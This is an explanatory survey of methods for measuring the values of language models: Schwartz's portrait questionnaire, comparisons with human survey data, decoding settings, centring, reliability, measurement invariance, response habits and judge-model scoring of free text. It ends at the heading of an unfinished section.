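# Measuring the Values of Language Models: Likert Ratings and Comparison with Human Survey Answers

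## Values, rating scales and opinion surveys

A language model is a computer program, trained on a very large amount of text, that continues the text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. People ask them about taxes, religion, raising children and many other subjects on which humans disagree, and the replies tend to favour some values over others. Since the early 2020s, researchers have tried to measure this tendency with methods from psychology and opinion polling. Most either have the model rate statements on a scale or compare its survey answers with those of a human population. The topic of equality illustrates how the two methods differ.

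Psychologists measure how much someone cares about equality by describing a person who cares about it and asking how similar the respondent is to that person. The European Social Survey, a poll that interviewers carry out across Europe every two years, describes someone who thinks it important "that every person in the world should be treated equally" and who wants equal opportunities for everyone. Respondents pick one of six answers, which researchers usually code from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). The average in 2012 was 4.97 across 29 countries and 5.07 in Germany, according to the German social science institute GESIS. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3 Pro, a questionnaire containing almost the same portrait. The researcher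 averages a model's rating of this portrait with its ratings of the other portraits that express the same value. This average is the value score, which measures how strongly the model's responses favour that value.

A pollster would instead ask how big a problem the gap between rich and poor is. When YouGov (2026) asked Americans this in January 2026, 52% called it a very big problem, 28% a somewhat big one, 14% a minor one, and 6% no problem. Suppose a model given the same four options assigns them probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2% (these numbers are invented). The researcher treats these probabilities as an answer distribution rather than a score, and measures how far it is from the American one.

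A value score requires a theory that assigns each portrait to a value, but not data from a human population. An answer distribution means little without a human sample to compare it with, though it requires no theory of values.

### Value, attitude, opinion

Much of this research takes its idea of a value from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who describes a value as a desirable goal that applies across situations, matters more to some people than to others, and guides what they do. For example, someone who values equal treatment will look for it at work, in the family and in politics. Schwartz adds in *Basic Human Values* that people hold their values in an order of priority, which is one thing that distinguishes values from attitudes.

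In *Attitudes Can Be Measured* (1928), the Chicago psychologist Thurstone defined an attitude as all of a person's feelings, fears, beliefs and prejudices about a specified subject, such as peace and war. An opinion is an attitude put into words. Thurstone's example was the remark that the United States had made a mistake in entering the war against Germany. He was interested in the remark mainly as a sign of the attitude behind it.

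People's values are related to their attitudes. In the European Social Survey of 2002–03, more than 35,000 people filled in a values scale and also said whether they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Respondents who put more weight on conformity and tradition agreed less, and those who put more weight on universalism and hedonism agreed more. But inferring a value from an opinion is risky, because several values can lead to the same answer. Schwartz's *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, the chapter that recommended his scale to the European Social Survey, points out that a person who picks free speech as the country's most important goal may be a tolerant liberal or may belong to an intolerant fringe group that fears the government. The chapter also cites a study of a four-item test of "materialist" values. Replacing the item on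 fighting rising prices with one on creating jobs substantially changed the number of people who counted as materialists, and the direction of the change depended on whether the economy at the time suffered from unemployment or inflation.

A model that reproduces the American answers on rich and poor has therefore matched Americans' opinions, but it may not share the priorities behind them. Some researchers distinguish less sharply between opinions and values. In *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) treat attitude and opinion as synonyms and propose studying attitudes, opinions and values together, because a model trained on the writing of billions of people may express many perspectives rather than one.

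### Schwartz's ten values and the portrait questionnaire

Schwartz derived ten basic values from three needs that he considers universal: individuals' biological needs, the need to coordinate with other people, and the need for groups to survive.

| Value | Goal | Position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Novelty and excitement | Openness to change |
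| Hedonism | One's own pleasure | Between openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability, personal and social | Conservation |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking rules | Conservation |
| Tradition | Keeping the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
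| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

The rows follow the order in which Schwartz arranges the values around a circle, so universalism, at the bottom of the table, is next to self-direction, at the top. Neighbouring values have compatible goals; a person can often gain power and achieve success by the same act. Values on opposite sides conflict, since pursuing personal success tends to get in the way of helping others. Two axes summarise the circle: self-enhancement versus self-transcendence, and openness to change versus conservation.

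The evidence for this arrangement comes from asking people to rate many specific values, then plotting the values so that those with similar patterns of ratings lie close together. Schwartz reports that the circle appeared in samples from 67 countries, with about 64,000 respondents. The evidence is stronger for the circle's general shape than for its division into ten values. In the German data from 2012, GESIS estimates a correlation of 0.98 between achievement and power and of 0.92 between tradition and conformity, so the short form of the questionnaire barely distinguishes the values in each pair.

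That questionnaire is the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), and the equality portrait at the start of this section is one of its items. Each item describes in two short sentences what matters to a person. The portrait for self-direction describes someone who likes to have new ideas and do things in an original way, and one portrait for power describes someone who wants to be rich and own expensive things. After each portrait, respondents answer the question "How much like you is this person?" Schwartz deliberately left out the word "value" because his earlier survey had asked people to rate 56 abstract terms, such as social justice, as guiding principles in their lives, and respondents with little schooling found that hard. He simplified the wording of the PVQ until eleven-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood every item. He also had respondents compare the portrait with themselves,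 rather than themselves with the portrait, so that they would focus on the trait described instead of everything they know about their own character.

When Israeli students took both of Schwartz's questionnaires, their results for the same value correlated at 0.67 for security, 0.60 for power, 0.50 for tradition and 0.44 for conformity. Those correlations are respectable for such a short instrument, but two measurements of what should be the same value in the same person can still differ considerably.

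The PVQ comes in several lengths. The European Social Survey uses 21 portraits, and Zhang and colleagues gave their models 40. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) used a 57-item revision that divides the circle into 19 narrower values. In every version, the researcher averages the ratings for each value and normally subtracts the respondent's overall average, leaving only relative priorities.

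### The people on the other side of the comparison

Researchers who compare models with populations usually take the human answers from an existing survey. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) tabulates 25 such studies, and nine of them use the World Values Survey, more than use any other source. Political scientists began that survey in 1981 and have since run it in more than 120 countries. National teams aim for a random sample of everyone aged 18 or over and usually interview people at home. The samples Libovický used from the seventh wave range from 1,200 people in Czechia to 3,036 in China.

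The American sample consists of 2,596 people. They answered online or by telephone in April and May 2017, according to IHSN's *World Values Survey*, an entry in the catalogue of the International Household Survey Network. A researcher who tests a model against this wave in 2026 is therefore comparing it with Americans of nine years earlier, and some of the difference may be due to changes in Americans' views since then.

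One of its questions deals with equality of income. Respondents place themselves between 1 ("Incomes should be made more equal") and 10 ("There should be greater incentives for individual effort"). According to IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024), 19.9% of the Americans chose 1, which made it the most common answer; 17% chose 5, and 9.6% chose 10. The average works out at about 4.9. A model that answered 5 every time would come very close to that average while missing the large group at the egalitarian end, and this is a strong reason to compare whole distributions. Countries differ a great deal, too. In Singapore, the IHSN figures show, 2.8% chose 1 and 17.3% chose 10. (These are raw counts, without the weights that would make each sample representative.)

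An item like this one measures an opinion, as defined above, despite the survey's name. Schwartz complained that survey researchers commonly measure values through attitude questions about religion, work or politics, and studies of models that use their data measure values the same way.

Ma and colleagues note that most work on models' opinions relies on American polls. Much of it uses polls by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation in Washington. Santurkar and colleagues turned questions from Pew's American Trends Panel into OpinionQA, a dataset that several later studies reuse. Pew recruits the panel by writing to a random sample of home addresses, then weights the answers to match the adult population on gender, race, education, party and other traits. In May 2026, 10,091 panel members took part in a survey, 90% of those Pew approached (Pew Research Center, 2026).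 The response rate falls to 3% when it includes people who ignored the original invitation to join the panel or later dropped out. Weighting corrects for the traits Pew knows about, but not for other differences between people who join survey panels and people who do not.

A national average can also hide disagreement within a country. Wike, Fagan and colleagues (2025), in *Economic Inequality Seen as Major Challenge Around the World*, found that 76% of American liberals and 30% of American conservatives regard the gap between rich and poor as a very big problem, the widest left–right difference in any country they surveyed. What it means for a model to agree with people therefore depends largely on which people are surveyed.

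Two other sources describe countries by their scores on a few dimensions. The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede used answers from IBM employees to compare 53 nations and regions on four dimensions, including individualism and power distance (roughly, how readily people accept unequal power). Schwartz points out that most of the items concern work and that the dimensions distinguish national cultures, not individuals.

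The Inglehart–Welzel map places countries on two axes computed from the World Values Survey. According to the survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), the axis from traditional to secular-rational values tracks how large a role religion plays in a society, and the axis from survival to self-expression values tracks how free individuals are from obligations to kin when they plan their lives.

### How a language model produces an answer

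A person who ticks a box gives one answer. What a model gives depends on settings that the researcher controls. The model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a symbol such as the letter of an answer option. At each step it computes a number z for every token in its vocabulary and converts these numbers into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

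Here T is the temperature. At T = 1 the formula leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely tokens. The invented model from the beginning had probabilities of 60, 30, 8 and 2% for the four answers about rich and poor. At a temperature of 0.7, a common setting, these become about 70, 26, 4 and 0.5%.

Under sampling, the software then draws a token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so a thousand runs at T = 1 would give roughly 600 answers of "very big problem". A common variant, nucleus sampling, draws only from the most likely tokens that together hold, say, 90% of the probability. Under greedy decoding, which is equivalent to a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most likely token, and all thousand runs would give "very big problem". The same model can therefore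 look like a divided public or a unanimous one, depending on the decoding method.

Many models can also reason before they answer, that is, write out some steps or a justification first. The answer then depends on that text as well as on the question. If r stands for a possible piece of reasoning, the probability of answer a to question q is

P(a | q) = Σ_r P(r | q) · P(a | q, r)

Nobody can list every possible reasoning text r, so the researcher has to run the model many times and count the answers. When a long questionnaire is given in one conversation, each answer also depends on the model's earlier output, even without any reasoning. Rozen and colleagues gave their models all 57 portraits at once and told them to rate without explaining, so each rating became part of the text from which the model produced the next.

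The way a model's answers are generated can change them by more than nations differ from one another. Libovický had a small Mistral model reason before answering and measured the average squared gap between its answers and those of Americans, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was 0.022 with sampling and 0.188 with greedy decoding. The widest gap between any two national populations in the comparison, Germans and Iranians, was 0.069.

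### Stated and revealed preference

Whatever the settings, both procedures measure stated preferences, which are what a model's answers favour when a researcher asks about a value or an issue. Revealed preferences, a term from economics, are what its choices or writing favour when nobody raises the subject. For example, a model may give the equality portrait a 6 when asked to rate it. The same model may or may not split a bonus pool evenly among five employees when the prompt doesn't mention fairness, and how it divides the money is evidence of its revealed preferences.

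Schwartz knew that the ratings people give might be "lip-service", so he showed that they correlate with behavior, including how people vote, what they buy and which medical specialty they choose. All of that evidence comes from humans, so it does not show that a model's ratings correlate with its behavior. Thurstone doubted that actions were a safer guide than words, since a politician can be hospitable to someone he dislikes. He regarded both as fallible signs of an attitude that no one observes directly, and thought that only agreement among several signs could justify confidence.

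Models' questionnaire answers agree only partly with their responses to dilemmas. Zhang and colleagues gave ten models both the questionnaire and dilemmas that set one value against another, such as mass surveillance to prevent terrorism, and had another language model rate the dilemma responses on the same six-point scale. Relative to the other values, universalism, which the equality portrait expresses, scored lower in the dilemmas than on the questionnaire in eight of the ten models, by about half a point on average, and benevolence scored higher in all ten. The models' priorities changed order even though the dilemmas are still questions, and ones whose stakes a model can easily recognise, which places them somewhere between stated and revealed preference.

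## Value scores from questionnaire ratings

A model's ratings become a value profile in five steps.

1. The researcher presents the items, either as one long questionnaire in a single prompt or one at a time in separate conversations.
2. Software reads a number out of each reply. Some models refuse certain items or answer with a paragraph, and the researcher has to decide whether to discard such replies or count them as the midpoint of the scale.
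3. If an item describes someone who does not hold the value, its rating has to change direction. On a scale from 1 to 6, a rating of r becomes 7 − r. The PVQ has no such reverse-keyed items, but many personality questionnaires do.
4. The ratings of all items for one value, averaged, give the value score.
5. Centring subtracts the respondent's average over all items from each value score.

If x_ij is the rating of item j for value i, with k items for each of V values, the value score and the centred score are

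s_i = (1/k) Σ_j x_ij  and  c_i = s_i − (1/Vk) Σ_i Σ_j x_ij

Suppose two models each rate two items on benevolence, two on security and two on power. The second power item describes someone who does not care about being in charge. The ratings are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benevolence items | 6, 6 | 4, 4 |
| Security items | 6, 4 | 3, 3 |
| Power items as rated | 4, 3 | 2, 5 |
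| Power items after reversing the second | 4, 4 | 2, 2 |
| Value scores (benevolence, security, power) | 6, 5, 4 | 4, 3, 2 |
| Average of all ratings | 5 | 3 |
| Centred scores | +1, 0, −1 | +1, 0, −1 |

Before centring, model A's lowest score, for power, equals model B's highest, for benevolence. After centring, the two profiles are identical. Centring corrects a distortion if B only uses the lower end of the scale, but it removes a real difference if A's responses favour all three values more strongly. Centred scores also add up to zero, so when a model's score for one value rises, its score for at least one other must fall. A negative score means that the value scored below the model's average, not that the model opposes it.

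These scores can be calculated from any set of numbers. Interpreting them as the model's values requires three assumptions: that the items measure values in people, that they measure the same values in models, and that a rating reflects a disposition towards the thing described rather than a habit of agreeing.

### What the items track in people

For the PVQ, this premise is fairly well supported, since the circle of values recurs across countries and people's ratings correlate with their behavior. But the portraits are abstract, and people rarely ask chatbots to rate portraits. Researchers who wanted more realistic items have often collected texts and had annotators, or another language model, label the value each text expresses. These labels don't show whether people who hold a value agree with the texts labelled with it. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) checked samples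 from two labelled datasets by asking people how similar the texts were to their own thoughts. The pattern of agreement matched the label for 5% of the items from one dataset and 10% from the other.

Their own benchmark starts from 104 real queries, taken from chatbot conversations, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and the advice column Dear Abby. GPT-4o wrote five replies to each query from different points of view, making 520 query-reply pairs. The researchers had first asked it for replies that expressed a particular value, but only 11.25% did. Then 681 people, about 46 for each pair, answered the question "How similar is this response to your own thoughts?" on the six-point scale of the PVQ, and afterwards filled in the 21-item PVQ itself. A pair counts as an item for a value such as security if people's ratings of the reply correlate with their scores for that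 value at 0.3 or more.

This replaces annotators' impressions with evidence about people who hold the value, though 46 raters is a small sample. Of the 5,200 combinations of a pair and a value, 549 passed 0.3 in either direction. With 46 raters, about 4% of unrelated combinations, or some 220, would pass that threshold by chance. A large share of the items may therefore be unrelated to the values they are meant to measure, even in humans. Averaging over many items reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

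### Reliability and validity

Han and colleagues put the same question to 44 models in three wordings, each with the answer options in both orders, then averaged and centred the ratings. Most models scored high on benevolence, security and self-direction and low on power, achievement and tradition. To show that the benchmark measures something, the researchers reported its internal consistency, one kind of reliability. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, Lin (2027) distinguishes internal consistency from test–retest reliability (the same test gives the same score on another occasion) and parallel-forms reliability (a reworded version of the test gives the same score).

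Internal consistency is the degree to which items for the same value rise and fall together. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. In its standardised form, for k items whose average correlation with one another is r̄, it is

α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

In Value Portrait, alpha ranged from 0.76 for tradition to 0.96 for power, above the conventional threshold of 0.70. These values call for caution, partly because alpha grows with the number of items, so thirty items that correlate at only 0.1 reach 0.77. More importantly, a high alpha doesn't show why the items move together. If some models tend to give higher ratings than others, their scores will be higher on every item, and alpha will be high whatever the items are about. Memorization can have a similar effect. The standard questionnaires are widely available on the web, and Lin cites evidence that models answer them coherently when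 the phrasing is familiar but lose coherence when it isn't.

The other kinds of reliability have the same limitation. Test–retest reliability is almost perfect at a temperature of zero, but this does not show what the answers mean. Lin compares this to a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which gives its maximum reading every time. Reliability is still necessary, because random error limits a test's correlation with any other measure to the square root of the test's reliability. A test with a reliability of 0.40 cannot correlate above about 0.63 with even a perfect measure of the same thing. Yet only three of the fourteen instruments for measuring models' values or cultural orientation reviewed in *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) came with reliability statistics.

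*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) later reused the Value Portrait items, but scored each reply by the probability that a model would generate it instead of asking for ratings. If the items for a value belong together in models, replies that express benevolence should have similar probabilities, and these should differ from the probabilities of replies that express power. In four Qwen models, the value labels accounted for between 3.4% and 7.0% of the variation. Randomly shuffled labels accounted for about 4% on average, and none of the four results was clearly better than chance. This is a good reason not to treat a high alpha as conclusive. However, it is weaker evidence against model values than it appears, because a reply's total probability also depends on its length, which may have hidden real differences.

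### The human structure of values in models

Another check is whether a model's ratings have the same structure as human ratings. People across cultures tend to rank benevolence near the top and power near the bottom, and people who rate one value highly tend to rate the values opposite it on the circle lower. Rozen and colleagues looked for both patterns in six models, including GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, using 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups as the standard.

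Correlations between values require respondents who differ from one another, so the researchers ran each prompt 300 times and treated every run as a respondent. One prompt contained only the questionnaire's instructions. Others told the model to answer as someone with a certain name, as a person of a certain age, gender, occupation and hobby, or as a character that a model had invented. The prompt they called a value anchor told it to answer as a person who cares about one particular thing, such as "obeying all rules and laws". From the correlations they drew a map of the 19 values for each model and prompt, rotated it to fit the human map as closely as possible, and added up the squared distances that remained. A misfit of 0 would mean that the maps coincide. At a temperature of zero the results included these:

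| Model | Instructions only | Name | Demographic details | Invented character | Value anchor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.10 |

The prompt affected the results more than the model did. When the prompt contained only instructions, the ratings either hardly varied from run to run or were inconsistent across items for the same value, and GPT-4's ranking of the values had very little relation to the human ranking. With value anchors, the models' maps came close to the human circle because the anchor affects every rating. The anchored value gets the highest score, and scores fall with distance around the circle, reaching their lowest point on the opposite side.

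So these models could answer as a person with a given priority and fill in the rest of that person's values plausibly. But the variation that produced the circle came from the researchers' list of anchors, not from the models. Rozen and colleagues concluded that models "cannot be treated as 'individuals'" with a coherent set of priorities. Agreement on the ranking was high for most combinations of model and prompt, but a model that gave its highest ratings to whatever sounds nicest would also put benevolence at the top and power at the bottom.

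The models in that study date from 2023 and 2024. Later research has found the human structure in models that were not assigned a role for each run. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) searched a model for activation patterns corresponding to each of Schwartz's ten values. The parts of these patterns shared between values the model expressed by default and values it expressed on instruction aligned with the circle, with two dimensions capturing 72.5% of the variation. This structure could be a value system, or it could be knowledge of what the words mean, since a model trained on a lot of text will have learnt that ambition and selflessness tend to conflict, even if it favours neither.

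Models sometimes confuse one value with another. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) asked models which of the ten values a situation expressed. The models named the right one 68.3% of the time and had it among their top three 89.2% of the time. The severity of the mix-ups varied by model version. If a model mistakes a security item for a conformity item, its security score will partly measure conformity.

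In the most recent large study, *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) interpret the lack of variation differently from Rozen and colleagues. They queried 106 models 150,000 times each across 625 scenarios and placed the answers in the same ten-dimensional space as those of about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. Of the 21 models they present in detail, 11 varied less than any national population. Most models were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other. The researchers take this tight cluster as evidence that models do have values, in the sense of a stable structure of preferences, though narrower and more idealised ones than people have. On this view, a single respondent with settled priorities should fill in 300 questionnaires almost identically. But the cluster shows only that something steady produces the answers,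 not that the ten dimensions mean the same thing in models as in people.

### Measurement invariance

Psychologists have a formal version of that question. They usually start from an equation in which each rating depends partly on the trait that the item is supposed to measure:

X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

Here X_i is the rating of item i, ξ is the strength of the trait, α_i is the item's baseline and ε_i is noise. The factor loading λ_i says how much the rating changes when the trait does. Factor analysis estimates the loadings from the way ratings correlate across respondents. The resulting pattern, that is, how many traits the items reflect and which items load on which trait, is the factor structure of the test. A test has measurement invariance if respondents with the same trait strength have the same distribution of ratings whichever group g they belong to:

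F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

A person and a model that valued security equally would then rate the security portraits the same, apart from random variation. Weaker versions require only equal loadings.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a personality item, "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which belongs to the trait of open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, the item's loading on that trait is 0.60, so open-mindedness accounts for 36% of the variation in its ratings. When they gave GPT-4 the questionnaire 100 times, the loading was 0.25, so the trait accounted for about 6% of the variation, and the item loaded almost as strongly on neuroticism. The analysis excluded 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4's answers to them never varied.

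An obvious objection to this comparison is that the human loading comes from differences between 470 people, whereas the GPT-4 loading comes from one model answering repeatedly. One person who took the test 100 times would probably not reproduce the human structure either. Sühr and colleagues accept that treating a model as a population is disputable, but add that other ways of creating variation, such as assigning characters, also did not produce invariance.

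Comparing many different models avoids the problem. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on personality, emotion, well-being, values and other subjects, with each item in a separate request. The questionnaires included Schwartz's older value survey and a scale of eight statements about "gavagai", a word with no meaning. The researchers reduced each questionnaire to one score per model and looked for the weighted combination of the 45 scores that accounted for the most variation between models. This first component explained 47.1% of the variance, and the next explained 12.0%. If the 45 scores were unrelated, the first component would explain roughly 8% by chance with 50 models.

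A model's position on this single dimension therefore predicts much of how it scores on tests of empathy, mindfulness, need for closure and many other traits. When the researchers compared the items at the dimension's two ends, they found that models at one end were readier to endorse statements about feelings, bodily sensations and inner life. They also told the models to answer as a typical human and built a score from the items on which the models then disagreed less. That score correlated with the dimension at 0.86. Three psychology students rated 289 of the items on six properties concerning what an item implies about a person. Items about inner life tended to go with one end of the dimension and socially desirable items with the other, but the six properties together explained only 22.1% of the differences between items, so most of what drives the dimension is still unexplained. Models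 from the same developer can also score very differently on it. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42, while GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34, the lowest of all the models.

The study gives serious reason for caution about value scores but does not directly refute them. Reducing a questionnaire to its strongest factor tends to pick out whatever general tendency runs through the answers, and it combines Schwartz's ten values into one number. The researchers also did not centre the value ratings, a step that would have removed some of any general tendency. No human sample took the same 45 questionnaires, so the study doesn't establish how large the first component would be in people. Still, the study makes it hard to defend giving a model a human questionnaire and treating the raw score as a measure of the human trait.

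### Agreement and other habits of answering

The remaining assumption is that a rating reflects a disposition and not a habit. The best-known habit in surveys is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, which changes human answers by around 10%. If acquiescence adds b points to every rating, centring removes it from the PVQ, because b raises each value score and the overall average equally. Reverse keying removes it within a single trait, because b raises the score on one item and lowers the score on its reversed counterpart by the same amount.

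Reverse keying can also hide the habit. A model that answers 5 to everything on a six-point scale gets a 5 on the ordinary items and a 2 on the reversed ones, for an average of 3.5. Sühr and colleagues point out that human averages on personality tests are often near the midpoint too, so a model that ignores the items can get scores that look human. On the PVQ, giving every item the same rating would produce a flat profile, with every centred score at zero. Smaller models in the Value Portrait study had similar scores on all ten values, which might mean that they have no priorities or that they tend to give the same rating whatever the item.

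Whether models tend to agree depends on how the question is asked. Lin argues that training on human feedback can reward agreement, and cites models that endorsed both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, did not find the human tendency to agree. He gave five models nine tasks on legal texts, such as deciding whether a contract clause is valid, and compared a neutral choice between two named options with yes/no versions of the same question. When asked in English to choose between the two options, GPT-4o picked the second 1,265 times out of 3,394. When asked whether the first option was correct, it answered "no", which is equivalent to picking the second, 2,145 times. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

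In Braun's counts, models rejected the first option more often when the question singled it out. This pattern fits the counts better than his conclusion that the models favour the word "no" regardless of what it implies. When asked in English whether they disagreed with the first option, all five models said "yes" more often than their neutral answers would predict (GPT-4o did so 1,918 times). The neutral version always named that option first, so a preference for whatever comes first could have inflated its share of the neutral answers. Under either explanation, the human correction for acquiescence does not carry over to the models. The questions had right answers, so the results may not extend to ratings of values.

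Centring and reverse keying don't correct for a response habit that depends on an item's content. A model trained to give socially acceptable answers will rate portraits of helpful people highly and portraits of people who want to dominate others poorly, and centring will preserve that contrast. Such training would produce the typical profile in Value Portrait, with high benevolence and low power, and Han and colleagues themselves suspect that safety training explains it. A consistent preference for helpfulness could still count as a value, wherever it came from, but only if it also appears in what the model does outside questionnaires.

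### Human tests and tests built for AI

Sühr and colleagues argue that these problems are reason enough to stop giving human tests to AI systems. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which will display a number even though the robot has no pulse. Psychologists choose and weight test items using data from a particular human population, and the theory behind a test summarises differences between beings with bodies and social lives. The items, their weights and the theory may not apply to a language model. Sühr and colleagues want researchers to start from how models differ from one another and build new tests around those differences. Lin, who is more conciliatory, proposes keeping the role that a concept plays in psychological theory, but redefining the concept to suit a computational system and collecting fresh evidence for the new definition.

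Such tests are hard to build because calibration needs a sample from a population, and it is unclear what a representative sample of language models would be. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of them derived from a handful of originals. It is also unclear whether one model counts as an individual or as a population, and a test calibrated on this year's models may not suit next year's. Even Value Portrait, whose items come from real conversations, keeps Schwartz's ten values and chooses its items by their correlation with a human questionnaire.

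People who think models have values can also accept nearly all of this criticism. When invariance fails, as Sühr and colleagues say, "either the test is flawed" or the trait differs between the groups, and we can't tell which from the statistics. Suppose that every model gives the portrait about equal treatment a 6. The item then has no variance, so it cannot load on any factor or help compare the models, which might still differ a great deal in how equally they treat people. Zhang, Chen and colleagues base their case for model values on the regularity of answers across hundreds of scenarios, which a bad loading on one questionnaire does not undermine.

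Under this defence, no result could count against the claim that models have values, because a human-like score counts as evidence of values and an odd score counts as evidence of a bad test. Both Sühr and colleagues and Lin therefore use a stricter definition of validity, in which the attribute must exist and changes in it must cause changes in the score. Researchers can try to alter a model's values and check whether the score changes, which they can seldom do with people.

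Han and colleagues ran a modest experiment of this sort, instructing GPT-4o to favour one value at a time and then giving it their benchmark. When they told it to favour universalism, power, hedonism or self-direction, that value's score rose the most. But the instruction to favour benevolence raised its benevolence score by only 0.11 and its security score by 1.08. They conclude that GPT-4o lacks a deep understanding of benevolence. Their benevolence items seem at least as likely to be the cause, since many may have passed the selection by chance. On the PVQ portraits that Rozen and colleagues used, anchoring a model on a value raised that value's score the most, on average. Giving GPT-4o the same benevolence instruction with both sets of items would help to show whether the problem is in the model or the test.

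## Value scores assigned to free text

A researcher can also measure values without asking the model for a rating. The model writes an answer in its own words, such as advice to a user, and a second program assigns the text numerical scores. Ren, Ye and colleagues (2024) prefer this method in *ValueBench* because chatbots often refuse to rate themselves and advice is closer to what users ask for. The drawback is that the result depends on the scoring program as well as the model being tested. The scoring program is often itself a language model, known as a judge model.

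### Presence, direction and strength

Suppose a user asks whether to accept a promotion, and a model replies: "Turn it down. Being the boss and having people look up to you isn't worth missing your children's evenings, and your current job is a little safer anyway." A scale could record whether a value is present in this reply, whether the reply supports or opposes it, or how strongly it does so. The scores below are invented.

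| Value | Present (0 or 1) | Direction (−1 to +1) | Strength (0 to 10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power | 1 | −1 | 8 |
| Benevolence | 1 | +1 | 8 |
| Security | 1 | +1 | 2 |
| Tradition | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A program that only detects values would score power, benevolence and security the same. One that records only strength would give power and benevolence the same score, even though the reply rejects power. Some judges combine the columns into a single rating, from 1 to 6, of how far a text reflects a value. On that scale, power, which the reply rejects, and tradition, which it does not address, would both get a 1.

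### Scoring support and opposition

ValueBench measures direction. It draws on 44 published questionnaires, including the PVQ, and works in four steps.

1. GPT-4 Turbo rewrites each statement as a yes-or-no question from someone seeking advice. "I dislike unpredictable situations" becomes "Should I dislike unpredictable situations?"
2. The model under test answers in at most 50 words.
3. GPT-4 Turbo, now acting as the judge, rates how far the answer leans towards yes, from 0 (no) to 10 (yes).
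4. The researchers reverse the ratings of reverse-keyed items (r becomes 10 − r) and average the ratings for each value.

The judge's task is fairly easy because the questionnaire already assigns each item to a value, so the judge doesn't have to recognise any. But a score of 5 could mean that the answer weighed both sides or that it avoided the question. Many scores were also close to the end of the scale. On the PVQ items, the six models scored between 9.2 and 10 for universalism and between 9.5 and 10 for self-direction, which leaves little room to tell them apart. For power, they scored between 1.3 and 4.

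Generative Psychometrics for Values (GPV), which Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, needs no questionnaire and can score any text. First, GPT-3.5 Turbo splits the text into "perceptions", short statements that make sense on their own and express a view, such as "I believe that everyone deserves equal rights and opportunities." Then ValueLlama, a version of Llama 3 8B that the researchers trained for this purpose, estimates whether each perception is relevant to a given value. If the probability of relevance is above 0.5 and ValueLlama classifies the perception as supporting or opposing the value, its score is

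w = p(support) − p(oppose)

With probabilities of 0.85 and 0.05, for instance, w is 0.80. Otherwise the perception counts as unmeasured for that value, not as zero. The value score is the average over the measured perceptions.

w reflects ValueLlama's confidence about the direction, not the strength of the remark, so a lukewarm remark that clearly favours a value can score 0.95 and a passionate but ambiguous one can score 0.2.

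In a test on 200 questionnaire items, ValueLlama judged relevance correctly 90.0% of the time and direction 91.5% of the time. Always answering "support" would have scored 73% on direction, since 146 of the items supported their value, which makes the 91.5% less impressive. Questionnaire items are also tidier than the statements GPT-3.5 Turbo extracts from ordinary text, although human annotators found that the extracted statements met the researchers' criteria in over 85% of cases.

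Ye and colleagues compared GPV with questionnaires and ValueBench on 17 models. With the two older methods, almost all of Schwartz's values correlated positively, even those on opposite sides of his circle. This suggests that some models score higher on everything, but centring the scores did not restore the expected pattern. The GPV scores came closer to the circular pattern. However, Ye and colleagues suggest that ValueLlama, which does the scoring, learnt from its training how values relate to one another. Some of the pattern may therefore come from ValueLlama rather than the 17 models.

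The value scores were also used to predict which models were safer according to a separate benchmark. Predictions from GPV were right 85.6% of the time, compared with 67.8% for ValueBench and 56.7% for questionnaires. But for this test GPV scored the models' answers to prompts from the safety benchmark itself, while the other methods used their usual items. Some of GPV's advantage may come from having more relevant text to score.

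### Scoring strength

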